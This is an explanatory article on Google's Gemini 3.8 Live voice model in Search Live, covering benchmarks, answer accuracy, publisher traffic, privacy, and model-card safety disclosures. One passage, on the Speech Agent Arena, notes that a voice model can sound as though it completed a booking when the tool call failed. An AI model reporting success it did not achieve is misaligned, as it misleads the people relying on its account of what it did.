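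She finds a number on the old part and reads it aloud. If the model gets every digit right, it can look for a replacement. She could also hold the part up to the camera so the model could check the number.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live could probably have handled most of this conversation, since it also accepted pictures and supported both languages. With 3.8 Live, she might notice a shorter silence during the first search, a smoother change to English and fewer mistakes with the part number. A user who didn't know about the switch could easily miss these improvements.

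### What Google left unsaid

Google didn't disclose how much reasoning Gemini 3.8 Live does in Search Live. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, took 2.98 seconds to respond at its highest thinking level and 0.96 seconds at its lowest, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. Google never revealed which level Search Live used for that model either.

Developers can't adjust the reasoning in 3.8 Live, but Google may have more control over its own custom version. Without knowing the old and new settings, it is hard to predict whether users would have found the September model faster. The switch could have removed a noticeable delay if Search Live had previously used a high thinking level, but it may have made replies slightly slower if Search Live had used the lowest.

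The available timings don't show whether the switch made Search Live faster or slower. Google's figures imply at least 1.2 seconds for 3.8 Live, compared with 0.96 seconds for its predecessor, but the two numbers come from different tests, and neither includes the time Search Live spends on web searches.

Google also published no before-and-after results for Search Live, such as how long users waited for an answer, how often they had to repeat a question, or how many gave up and typed instead. It very likely collects such figures when it changes a product on this scale. The benchmark scores it released with the models come from other settings, such as customer service calls.

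Nobody outside Google seems to have published a hands-on test of Search Live with the new model. Schwartz relayed Patel's claims and video but did not report trying the feature. Wheatley wrote about the models in general and treated the benchmark results with some caution. The Bubble's *Developers can create real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026) covered the release for developers, and the guides by Ganglani and Digital Matters are about building separate applications. The video shows Search Live in use, but Google had reason to pick a conversation that went well.

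A fair comparison of the two models would use the same spoken questions, background noise and web access for both. Search Live users couldn't make one after 15 September, because Google had replaced the old model for everyone. Developers still could through the Gemini API, where Google had set no shutdown date for 3.1 Flash Live by late September, according to Digital Matters. An API test could show how the models differ, but it would not cover Google's custom version or the search system around it.

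## What tests show about Gemini 3.8 Live

The scores that drew the most attention in September 2026 belong to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which Search Live did not receive. Wheatley listed its scores as 82.6 on Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Index, 68.6% on τ-Voice, 35.1% on τ-Voice-banking and 97.7% on Big Bench Audio. Some coverage confused the two models because their names are similar. For example, Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, credited both with the 82.6.

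The model in Search Live scored 74.5 in mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The table compares it with Extended Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis tested the older model at its lowest and highest thinking settings.

| Test | 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 3.1 Flash Live (high) | 3.8 Live | 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) |
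|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to Speech Index | 64.2 | 72.0 | 74.5 | 82.6 |
| Big Bench Audio | 71.3% | 96.6% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
| Full Duplex Bench | 72.3% | 74.3% | 96.1% | 91.9% |
| τ-Voice | 26.2% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| Speech Agent Arena, preference rating | 1089 | 1062 | 1074 | 966 |
| Speech Agent Arena, task success | 74.6% | 71.8% | 93.2% | 89.1% |
| Time to first audio | 0.96 s | 2.99 s | 1.18 s | 1.35 s |
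| Cost per hour of incoming audio | $1.50 | $1.75 | $0.84 | $3.50 |

The results are for the developer versions of the models, not for Search Live's custom one.

### Spoken puzzles and the cost of thinking time

Big Bench Audio tests whether a model can solve reasoning problems it hears. Artificial Analysis adapted the questions from Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult written problems, and released the test in December 2024 with *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*. Synthetic voices read out 1,000 questions, each of which requires the model to judge whether an argument is valid, follow directions, count objects, or work out who is lying.

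In a sample question from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the model has to count three blackberries, two strawberries, three oranges and six single fruits, for a total of 14. Another AI model compares each reply with the official answer and marks it right or wrong, so Gemini 3.8 Live's score of 91.7% means it got 917 questions right.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored much higher on this test when it had more time to think. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Artificial Analysis measured a score of 95.9% with a 2.98-second response time at the high thinking setting, and 70.5% with 0.96 seconds at the minimal one. That is a gain of 25.4 percentage points for about two more seconds, but puzzles like these benefit unusually from extra reasoning. A model that can keep a running tally before it speaks will count fruit better than one that has to start talking almost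 at once.

In May, Artificial Analysis changed its grader to better recognise correct answers in long replies. As a result, the older model's scores on the current leaderboard are slightly higher, at 96.6% and 71.3%, and these are the ones to compare with Gemini 3.8 Live's.

The new model has no adjustable thinking setting, so the two models can't be compared at the same setting. It scored 20 points higher than its predecessor did at the minimal setting, with 0.22 seconds more delay. It scored five points lower than the predecessor did at the high setting but started speaking 1.8 seconds sooner. The new model therefore reasons much better than the old one if Search Live had used the minimal setting, but is slightly worse at puzzles if it had used high.

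Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on the same puzzles. A question such as how long to boil an egg needs less reasoning, so the older model at its high setting probably responded faster in ordinary conversation than the 2.99 seconds measured on the puzzles.

Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live repeats the March scores but misdescribes Big Bench Audio. It lists audio captioning, accent identification and sound recognition among the skills covered. The dataset tests none of these, so the 95.9% score is not evidence that the model recognises accents.

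The same document has results from Audio MultiChallenge, a test run by the data company Scale AI. It checks whether a model follows instructions, remembers earlier context and handles spoken corrections over a long conversation, so it is closer to how people ask follow-up questions in Search Live. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% at high and 26.8% at minimal. The launch results Wheatley listed for the 3.8 models don't include this test.

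They also don't include ComplexFuncBench Audio, a travel-booking test on which Google's December 2025 model scored 71.5%. In a test Google ran itself, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8% at its high setting.

### Knowing when to talk

Full Duplex Bench covers the rhythm of conversation. "Full duplex" describes a system that can listen while it speaks. Artificial Analysis uses part of the benchmark to check four behaviours:

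- staying silent when the user pauses mid-sentence
- replying promptly when the user has finished
- dealing with what the user says in an interruption
- carrying on when the user only murmurs "mm-hmm"

The score is a weighted average of how often the model gets these right. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%, while its predecessor scored 72.3% with minimal thinking and 74.3% with high thinking. This is the cleanest comparison between the two models because the older one's thinking setting hardly affected its score. It is also the best evidence for Patel's promise of more natural conversation. The older model was more likely to stop partway through a long set of repair instructions if the user said "mm-hmm".

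The size of any improvement in Search Live depends partly on the silence wait Google has set there, since a badly chosen wait could reduce it.

### Customer service calls

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test conversation and task completion together, with realistic audio. The model plays a customer service agent for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. If a caller wants to change a flight, for example, the model has to look up the booking, apply the airline's policy and make the change.

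The caller is another AI model, GPT-4.1, speaking through a synthetic voice. Some of the voices have strong accents, and one portrays a woman in her eighties who needs help with technology. The version used for the scores in the table has 278 scenarios. After each call, software compares the company's database with the one correct result, so a model that changes the flight but charges the wrong fee fails the whole task.

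Gemini 3.8 Live completed 30.1% of these tasks, against 68.6% for Extended Thinking. It did slightly better than its predecessor at the minimal setting and clearly worse than its predecessor at the high setting. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, a rival already on sale, completed 38.0% even at its minimal setting.

The cheaper model is weak on long calls where it has to apply a policy, which seem to need the kind of reasoning that Google left out of it. One mistake is enough to fail a task, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of what the model told callers was wrong.

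### What people preferred

Wheatley reported that Gemini 3.8 Live came second in the Speech Agent Arena, where people talk to the models. Artificial Analysis pays screened participants to complete the same task with two models, without knowing which is which, and then choose the conversation they preferred. In an example from its *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a new patient booking a dental check-up gives a member number, asks for Tuesday at 9:30, takes the earliest free morning if that slot has gone, and asks the model to read the booking back.

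Artificial Analysis uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 is fixed at 1000. Gemini 3.8 Live is rated 1074, so it should win about 60% of its comparisons with that model.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting ranked first, 15 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Live in second place. Google had just removed the older model from Search Live, though Search Live may have used a different setting. The gap is too small to mean much. It predicts a 52 to 48 split in people's preferences, and before the new model joined, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gave the older model's rating a margin of about 30 points either way. There is no sign here that people enjoyed talking to the new model more.

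Participants did get more done with Gemini 3.8 Live. In 15 of the Arena's 35 scenarios, the model has to take an action such as making a booking. AI graders read the transcript and the record of tool calls, discard conversations in which the participant strayed from the task, and check that the model took the right final action with the right details. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2% of the remaining conversations and its predecessor in 74.6% at minimal, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

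Until then, Google's models had been pleasant to talk to but unreliable. Artificial Analysis noted in *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) that a conversation can sound as though the model has completed a request when the tool call has failed. A caller might hang up believing an appointment had been booked when it had not.

The tasks differ a lot in difficulty, which helps explain the gap between the 93.2% and the 30.1% on τ-Voice. Booking a check-up takes three tool calls and very little judgement. Many spoken searches are about as simple, which is a point in favour of Google's choice of model.

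Gemini 3.8 Live also has a higher preference rating than Extended Thinking. Extended Thinking was rated 966, so people would be expected to prefer Gemini 3.8 Live in about 65% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis found that preference generally rises as the delay before a reply falls, and Extended Thinking is slightly slower. Speed can't be the whole reason, though, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting took almost three seconds on the puzzles and still had a rating of 1062. The firm also noticed that the preferred models tended to sound more natural and produce fewer audio glitches.

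### The combined index and rival models

Artificial Analysis builds its index from four equal parts: Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, task success and a converted version of the Arena rating. The conversion estimates how often a model would beat an opponent rated 800:

Arena score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

For Gemini 3.8 Live, a rating of 1074 gives 82.9. The average of 91.7, 30.1, 93.2 and 82.9 is 74.5.

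Extended Thinking's 8.1-point lead comes entirely from τ-Voice, which alone puts it 9.6 points ahead. Gemini 3.8 Live is slightly ahead on the average of the other three parts. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis removed Full Duplex Bench, the test on which Gemini 3.8 Live improved most, from the index and replaced it with task success.

That change made the index a different test, so older scores can't be compared with the 82.6. In June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index with only three parts, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 69.5 at high and 56.6 at minimal.

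By early December, Artificial Analysis listed scores of 76.0 for Gemini 3.8 Live and 79.1 for Extended Thinking. It had meanwhile adopted a second version of τ-Voice, with fewer tasks and a different simulated caller. It considers the two versions' scores not comparable, so the drop from 82.6 doesn't show that Extended Thinking got worse.

Google's lead over its rivals was narrow. Blake gave OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra 81.5 at launch, 1.1 points behind Extended Thinking. By mid-November the OpenAI model had moved ahead with 83.2, and both Phonic 1 and Grok Voice 3.0 were close to 87.

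Gemini 3.8 Live scored 74.5, about level with the 75.2 of GPT-Realtime-2.1 at the high setting, but it was far cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis calculates cost by running 40 of its puzzles and dividing the bill by the length of the recorded questions. Gemini 3.8 Live cost $0.84 an hour and the OpenAI model cost $10.75. No other model with an index score cost less than Gemini 3.8 Live, and the cheapest from another company cost $3.00.

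Gemini 3.8 Live also cost just over half as much as its predecessor at the minimal setting, although their prices per token seem similar. The difference may be because it gives shorter answers, which would suit a search engine.

### The EVA-Bench claim

Wheatley also reported that Gemini 3.8 Live ranked first on EVA-Bench, a test from the business software company ServiceNow, but gave no score. The claim is hard to interpret because EVA-Bench ranks systems separately for accuracy and for the experience of the conversation. Different systems led the two rankings in *NOWAI-Bench*, ServiceNow's summary page from the second quarter of 2026.

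That page predates Gemini 3.8 Live, so it can't be used to confirm the claim. It also contains a placeholder entry for another benchmark, so its numbers may be unreliable. Google's model may have led one or both lists.

The test resembles τ-Voice. ServiceNow's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* describes a simulated caller who talks to the model over live audio, while the model has to use the right tools, follow the rules for the task and reach a result that software can check. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* lists 213 scenarios in the second edition, covering airline customer service, company IT support and human resources for healthcare. First place for accuracy would be surprising given the model's 30.1% on τ-Voice, but first place for experience would fit its other results.

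### From a dental booking to a web search

None of these tests measures whether a model can search the web and give a correct spoken answer. They may still be relevant to Search Live because a web search is also a tool call, so the skills overlap. A model that reliably books the earliest free morning should also be less likely to drop "for a gas oven" from a search about oven settings.

Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* presents tool use and turn-taking as general abilities of its voice models. This is more convincing for turn-taking than for tool use, because pauses in the middle of a question are much alike whatever the topic.

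The Arena is weaker evidence about the answers themselves, because its graders check the final action and its details but not whether everything the model said was true. A model could book an appointment for Tuesday, tell the caller it was for Thursday and still pass. This gap matters more for Search Live, which mainly provides spoken answers, than for a dental clinic, which mainly needs the booking to be right.

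The tests also supply reliable information, so a model can score well on all of them without having to choose between conflicting sources. A clinic's calendar shows whether 9:30 is free, and in the Arena's simpler scenarios the model's instructions already contain the swimming pool's opening hours. On the web, one page may have last year's hours and another may describe a different pool with the same name.

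Artificial Analysis's tests also don't use a camera, and τ-Voice is in English, so they can't support Google's claims about visual questions or switching between 97 languages. Another test in the τ family, τ-Entity, would be more relevant to people who read out part numbers, but the main leaderboard has no column for it. τ-Entity checks whether a model can take down a code, name or address correctly in three sound conditions, two of them poor, and gives credit only if all three attempts are right.

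The banking test, on which Extended Thinking scored 35.1% (34 of 97 tasks), is the closest to a test of search. In Artificial Analysis's version, called τ-Banking, the model works for a fictional bank and has to find the relevant policy among 698 documents before dealing with the caller's request. Artificial Analysis runs each task only once, so luck could move the score by about nine points in either direction.

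Neither Wheatley's list nor the main leaderboard has a banking score for Gemini 3.8 Live. It would probably score lower than Extended Thinking, which it trails by a wide margin on τ-Voice. A banking score would not measure how often Search Live gives wrong answers, because a model can find the right policy and still fail by making the wrong change to the account. Correct information is also easier to find in the bank's 698 documents than on the web, where anyone can publish a page and many pages are out of date.

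## Accuracy, web links and safety disclosure in spoken search

In September 2026, Google promised more helpful answers with web links, but nobody seems to have published a test of how often Search Live's answers are right. The closest evidence concerns AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results.

### How often Google's written answers are right

The AI start-up Oumi checked the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with one correct answer each. Oumi tested AI Overviews in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and again in February, after Google moved them to Gemini 3.

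The summaries were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Oumi probably ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions both times, which would mean about 650 wrong answers in October and 390 in February, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Over the same period, the share of correct answers that could not be confirmed from the pages Google linked to rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Combined with the accuracy results, this means that the share of all answers that were both correct and confirmable fell from about 54% to 40%, even though the newer system was correct more often.

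Oumi's study doesn't explain the decline. One possible reason is that a newer model contains more information from its training and relies less on the pages it retrieves. Its answer can then be correct even when the links beside it lead to pages that are only loosely related.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", as Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* reported, and it does have some. Oumi marked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes, as The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) pointed out. Google may also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. SimpleQA isn't a sample of what people ask Google. OpenAI, which created it, deliberately picked questions that its own models tended to get wrong, so everyday searches are probably easier.

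These objections weaken the 91% more than they weaken the comparison between rounds, because Oumi presumably used much the same questions and marking in both. The Decoder separately criticized the study for not including a comparison with ordinary search results. People also find wrong information on the websites they click through to.

The cited source was also a weak indicator of whether an answer was accurate. Of the 5,380 sources Oumi counted, Facebook was the second most cited and Reddit the fourth. Google cited Facebook in 5% of the accurate answers and 7% of the inaccurate ones, so a user who distrusted every answer with a Facebook link would mostly reject correct answers.

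From 19 May to 1 July 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) tested Google's AI search features on accounts set up as children's, with Google's SafeSearch filter working. The test included AI Mode, which Search Live is part of. In *Google Search*, Common Sense Media judged that the answers posed an unacceptable risk to children and were "not safe enough to be kids' default answer machine". It also asked Google to standardise its responses to searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

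That verdict is a risk rating for children and does not measure the error rate for adults. In March 2026, Google still limited Search Live to people aged 18 and over. But adults also ask about self-harm, and spoken replies to those questions need at least as much care as written ones.

### What carries over to speech

Search Live shares some causes of these errors. It relies on the same web pages, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came from the Gemini 3 family, as did the models behind the newer AI Overviews.

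Oumi's percentages don't apply to spoken search, because its questions reached Google as exact text, while a name or digit in a spoken question may be misheard. A voice model also has to start replying within a second or two, which leaves less time to compare pages. But a user who hears an odd answer can challenge it immediately, and the camera can show which object the question is about. It is hard to guess whether these differences make spoken answers more or less accurate overall.

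A conversation is also more likely than a single answer to contain an error. If each answer had a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a conversation with ten answers would contain at least one error 61% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because most questions are easier than SimpleQA's and because errors tend to cluster. An early error can also make later answers unhelpful even when they are accurate. For example, someone repairing a tap who is told the wrong name for a part may then get three accurate answers about the wrong part.

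### Hearing an answer instead of reading it

The links are on the phone's screen, but users are often looking at something else or have the phone locked in a pocket.

A reader can scan five links in a couple of seconds and notice that three lead to shops selling the product in question. A listener hears the answer one sentence at a time and can't see which link belongs to which claim. Naming every source aloud would quickly become tiresome with several sources per answer, and Google hasn't documented whether Search Live names any.

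According to Google's help pages, users can look back at the cited sources in a Search Live transcript. Opening the transcript ends the conversation, so they can't read it while they talk. By the time they check the sources, they may already have acted on the answer, for example by cutting a pipe or taking a tablet.

Two preregistered experiments suggest that people are less critical of what a conversational system tells them. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, asked participants to judge the credibility of accurate and partly inaccurate information. Participants received identically worded information from a voice assistant, a text chatbot or a static encyclopedia entry. They were better at noticing inaccuracies in the encyclopedia entry than with the voice assistant or the chatbot,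 whether or not the sources were named Alexa, ChatGPT and Wikipedia.

So the voice may not be the main problem. A user who switches from Search Live to typing in AI Mode is still in a conversation, and may be no more alert to mistakes. The participants were judging prepared material, and people may be more careful with their own questions, especially about money or health.

An older experiment had more favourable results for listening. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Length in Web Search Result Summaries over a Speech-only Communication Channel* (Trippas, Spina and colleagues, 2015) reports on crowd workers who read or listened to summaries of search results. For simple queries, listeners preferred shortened summaries and judged whether a result was relevant about as accurately as readers did. For queries with several aspects, their preferences were less clear. However, judging relevance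 is easier than judging truth, since a listener can tell that an answer is about linen dresses without knowing whether its advice is correct.

A short spoken answer is a reasonable way to deliver a simple fact, but it is much less suitable for comparing phone contracts or medicines, because the user needs to remember several claims and know where each came from.

### Publishers and lost visits

Unopened links also worry publishers, because most earn money from advertising or subscriptions, which depend on visits. Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025, arguing that the summaries used its journalism and reduced its traffic. Google called the claims meritless.

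The Pew Research Center (2025) measured this in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. It analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

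Part of that gap may exist because Google tends to show summaries for queries that a few sentences can answer, and some of those searches would have ended without a click anyway. Pew observed people's behaviour and didn't randomly assign summaries to searches, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of the summaries.

Google replied that Pew's method was flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative. Liz Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from Search to websites were "relatively stable" from a year earlier. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits after which people don't immediately return to the results. The post included no underlying figures.

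Both accounts could be true. If summaries appear on 18% of searches and cut the click rate on those searches from 15% to 9%, including clicks on links inside the summary, total clicks fall by about 7%. About 8% more searches would make up for that. Even if total clicks held steady, a publisher could still lose visitors to Reddit or YouTube.

Neither Pew nor Reid covered spoken search. People who aren't looking at the screen are unlikely to click more often than readers of written summaries, 1% of whom followed a link, and a website gets no visit from an answer heard with the phone locked. Google has published no click figures for Search Live, so publishers can't tell how much it affects them. For now, it probably affects them far less than AI Overviews, because many more people see those.

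### What Google's model cards cover

Google usually publishes safety information in model cards, and one of these covers Gemini 3.8 Live. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a single card for four audio models: 3.8 Live, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and two models that read text aloud. The card's listed update date is 24 September 2026, nine days after the switch. The details below come from the two previous audio cards, for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March and Gemini 3.5 Audio in August, which are the best guide to Google's approach. It is an inference that the September card takes the same approach.

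The March card reports three capability tests and no safety scores. Google DeepMind wrote that it ran automated and human evaluations during development, that specialist teams checked the model against its policies, and that ethics and safety reviews took place before release. It didn't say how many prompts these checks involved, whether the prompts were spoken, or how often the model failed.

The card lists six kinds of content that the policies are meant to prevent. One of them, medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus, is directly relevant to a search engine. The card doesn't report how often the model gave such advice aloud, which would have been useful.

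The card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the model's architecture, training data, known limitations, and risks and mitigations. Gemini 3 Pro takes in sound but replies in text. Its card can describe problems that the voice model inherited, such as making things up, but is unlikely to cover problems that arise in speaking.

Google also assessed the most serious dangers of 3.1 Flash Live indirectly, using its tests of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Google found that 3.1 Pro didn't reach any of these levels, so it concluded that 3.1 Flash Live was unlikely to reach them either.

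This argument is sensible for dangers that depend on a model being very capable, but not for ordinary voice problems, where the weaker model may well be worse. For instance, a less capable model is more likely to mishear the name of a drug, and text-based tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro wouldn't reveal that.

The August card follows the same pattern, with 3.7 Flash added as a second reference model. It gives more detail about the faults of Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, a speech translation model. Google DeepMind warned that the model's voice could shift after a long pause and that it could have trouble identifying the language when people had non-native accents, spoke similar languages or switched languages quickly. Three weeks later, Google advertised easy language switching in 3.8 Live. This is a different model and may not have the same faults, but a tester should check for them first.

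Google publishes safety results for some of its other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes scores based on written exchanges. Its *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, from the same month as the Search Live switch, reports automated safety results and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The two earlier audio cards are less detailed than these, although speech brings extra risks.

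Neither audio card describes a separate safety assessment of Search Live. This matters because Search Live adds web results, camera images and a custom version of the model. A model that refuses to give dangerous advice from its own training might still read it aloud from a web page. Google may well test for this before a launch, but it hasn't published any results.

### How OpenAI reported on its voice models

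Two months before the switch, OpenAI had published a more detailed account of its own voice models, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). It covers GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, which became the default voices for paying and free users. These models can pass difficult work to other OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested them with that ability on because people would use them that way.

OpenAI built two sets of safety tests for voice. The first uses real recordings from people who had agreed to share their conversations, after steps to remove personal information. OpenAI chose cases that its previous voice models had handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in normal use. The new models generally did as well as the old ones or better. GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance, where a user becomes too dependent on the system, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the smaller model's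 score on sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Neither drop was statistically significant.

For the second set, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to synthetic speech. This let it cover situations too rare to find in recordings. The new models matched or beat the old ones in every category. OpenAI cautioned that good results on these prompts may not carry over to real conversations, which are longer and more ambiguous and involve some persistent users.

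For the first set, OpenAI wrote that it transcribed the recordings, generated the model's response and evaluated it. If the model received the transcript and not the sound, the test would have missed anything that depends on tone of voice.

Testers inside and outside OpenAI also probed the models in several languages, with the protections around them removed. They looked for problems specific to sound, such as voices that sound like a child's, imitation of real people, attempts to identify a speaker, and distorted audio. They began before the models had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI added protections.

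The card also describes software that checks both sides of a live conversation as they talk. The software can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help as text or end the call. Intervening is harder in speech than in writing because a listener may have heard half a sentence before the software stops it. Google's two audio cards don't describe any equivalent for Search Live.

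OpenAI disclosed more than Google, but that doesn't show its models are safer. Google may have run similar tests without publishing them, and OpenAI tested its own models. The tests in OpenAI's card also cover harmful content but not whether answers are true or supported by their sources, which matters a great deal for search. Even if Google copied OpenAI's approach, Search Live users still wouldn't know how often its answers were wrong.

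### What the watermark can do

SynthID, the watermark in Google's generated speech, helps identify audio as AI-generated but doesn't check whether an answer is accurate. Wu and Ding presented it as a way to help prevent misinformation, and Google very likely kept it for 3.8 Live.

If someone recorded a Search Live answer about a vaccine and posted it as a doctor's voice, software that reads SynthID could identify the clip as Google's. Finding no watermark would prove much less, since the voice might come from another company's model, and a watermark is harder to detect in a poor recording made across a noisy room than in a clean file.

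The SynthID watermark is almost no help to a person listening live, because people can't hear it and those who opened Search Live already know that the voice is artificial. Someone who overhears the conversation would need to record it and run a check to find the watermark. The watermark also doesn't show whether an answer is accurate.

### Recordings, transcripts and camera images

Google changed its rules on saving Search Live conversations in 2026. Before the change, the Web & App Activity setting had a separate option for voice recordings, which was off by default, according to the March version of Google's *Manage audio recordings in your Web & App Activity*.

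In May, 9to5Google reported that Google was introducing a setting called Search Services History for Search, Maps, Translate and several other products. Google rolled it out over several months, so Search Live users may not all have been under the same rules on the day of the September switch.

With the new setting on, Google saves transcripts of Search Live conversations to the user's account. It also saves the recordings if the "Save media" box is ticked. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* lists audio and video recordings among the saved media and mentions Search Live, so the recordings probably include camera input. It is less clear whether Google keeps continuous video or only the still images that the model receives.

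If users turn off "Save media" but keep the rest of their history on, Google still stores the transcripts. If they turn off the whole setting, new conversations stay out of the account's history and out of AI training, unless the user sends feedback, according to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*. Google still uses the conversation to respond and collects some data that isn't tied to the account.

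Turning the history off gives users more privacy, but it also removes the easiest way to check earlier answers, because saved transcripts let users return to the sources.

Google may use saved history to train its generative AI models. 9to5Google quoted a notice listing Search Live among the features that saved media helps improve. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, may read queries and answers to judge whether a response was inaccurate or harmful. Google says it first disconnects the data from the user's account and filters out identifying details. It also says it asks permission before giving anyone's media to outside reviewers. Google doesn't use history from school accounts to train generative models.

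Users choose how long their history stays in the account, but Google keeps the disconnected training data for up to four years. Google doesn't promise on its help page that deleting a conversation also removes it from that data, and it may have no easy way to find the conversation there once the link to the account is gone.

Disconnecting a recording from an account doesn't make it anonymous. A person's voice can identify them, and a camera pointed at a leaking tap may also capture the name and address on a nearby letter. Other people in the room may be recorded too, but only the person holding the phone controls the settings.

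## Replacement by Gemini 4 Live and the pace of Google's deployments

Gemini 3.8 Live was Search Live's announced model for 78 days. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented its successor on 2 December 2026, and within the hour Schwartz reported that Gemini 4 Live was already powering Search Live.

Other reports described the change as still under way. McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* that the rollout was starting that day. *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported that the model was gradually reaching Search's live conversation feature. Most likely, the model was in place and only its new on-screen visuals were still to come, since Google had promised those worldwide "over the coming weeks". But some users may have kept the old model for a while. The word "already" could also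 mean that Google made the switch before announcing it, in which case Gemini 3.8 Live ran for fewer than 78 days.

Gemini 4 Live also ended a split from September, when Google gave Search Live the cheaper of two voice models and the Gemini app the stronger one. Both products now use the new model, which has adjustable thinking levels. Google may still set a lower level in Search Live, so Search Live's answers may not be as good as the Gemini app's.

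### Visual answers beside the spoken ones

Google's examples of the new visuals are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions. The visuals appear while the voice is talking, and the user can continue the conversation while looking at them.

They should help most with answers that are hard to follow by ear. Comparing three phone contracts by price, data allowance and cancellation fee involves nine numbers. Reading them aloud takes perhaps half a minute, and by the end most listeners will have forgotten the first few. A table lets the user compare them at a glance, and the voice can explain which contract suits someone who rarely uses mobile data. Someone who misses a step in repair instructions can look at the screen instead of asking to hear it again. Users could already read Search Live's transcript, but opening it ended the conversation.

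None of this helps someone whose phone is locked in a pocket, or who is lying under a sink.

The visuals may make some mistakes easier to catch, because a user can check a price in the table against its source page. They could also make a wrong answer more convincing, since a neat table looks as if a person has checked it. If the software produces the speech and the table separately, the two might not match.

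Google hasn't explained how Search Live makes them. For typed searches, Google had earlier given AI Mode layouts that Gemini 3 designs for each question, some with interactive tools and simulations. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described this in December 2025 as a move away from fixed templates. About a year later, Search Live may be using a simpler form of the same system.

The visuals are the only new feature that Google announced for Search Live. It put new voices, with local accents from six countries, in the Gemini app. Gemini 4 Live also has new abilities that Google offers to developers, such as copying a particular voice. Another is proactive video, which lets the model speak up when the camera picture changes. This would suit Search Live well, because somebody bleeding a radiator could ask to be told when water appears.

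### What the new speed implies about Gemini 3.8 Live

Google says that Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds to produce its first sound, more than three times faster than Gemini 3.8 Live. This implies that the older model took more than 1.17 seconds in the same test. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) puts the older model's delay at "over one second", which is consistent with this.

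Artificial Analysis had measured 1.18 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Live, which is 3.03 times 0.39. The match is so close that Google may have used the same test, in which developer versions of the models answer spoken puzzles without searching the web, but this is a guess. McNeal and AlternativeTo report the 0.39 seconds but not the questions, the thinking level, the connection type or the moment timing began.

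Search Live users will probably notice a smaller difference than "three times faster" suggests. If the software waits 0.8 seconds (the default for developers) to be sure that the user has finished, and a web search takes one second, the answer would begin after 2.98 seconds (0.8 + 1.18 + 1) with Gemini 3.8 Live and 2.19 seconds with Gemini 4 Live. That saves about 0.8 seconds, but only about a quarter of the total wait. A slow mobile connection would add to both totals and shrink the relative gain.

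The first sound a model makes may not be the start of its answer, either. AlternativeTo reports that Gemini 4 Live can respond immediately while it runs several tool calls in the background. A model can therefore improve on this measure just by saying "let me look that up" first more often.

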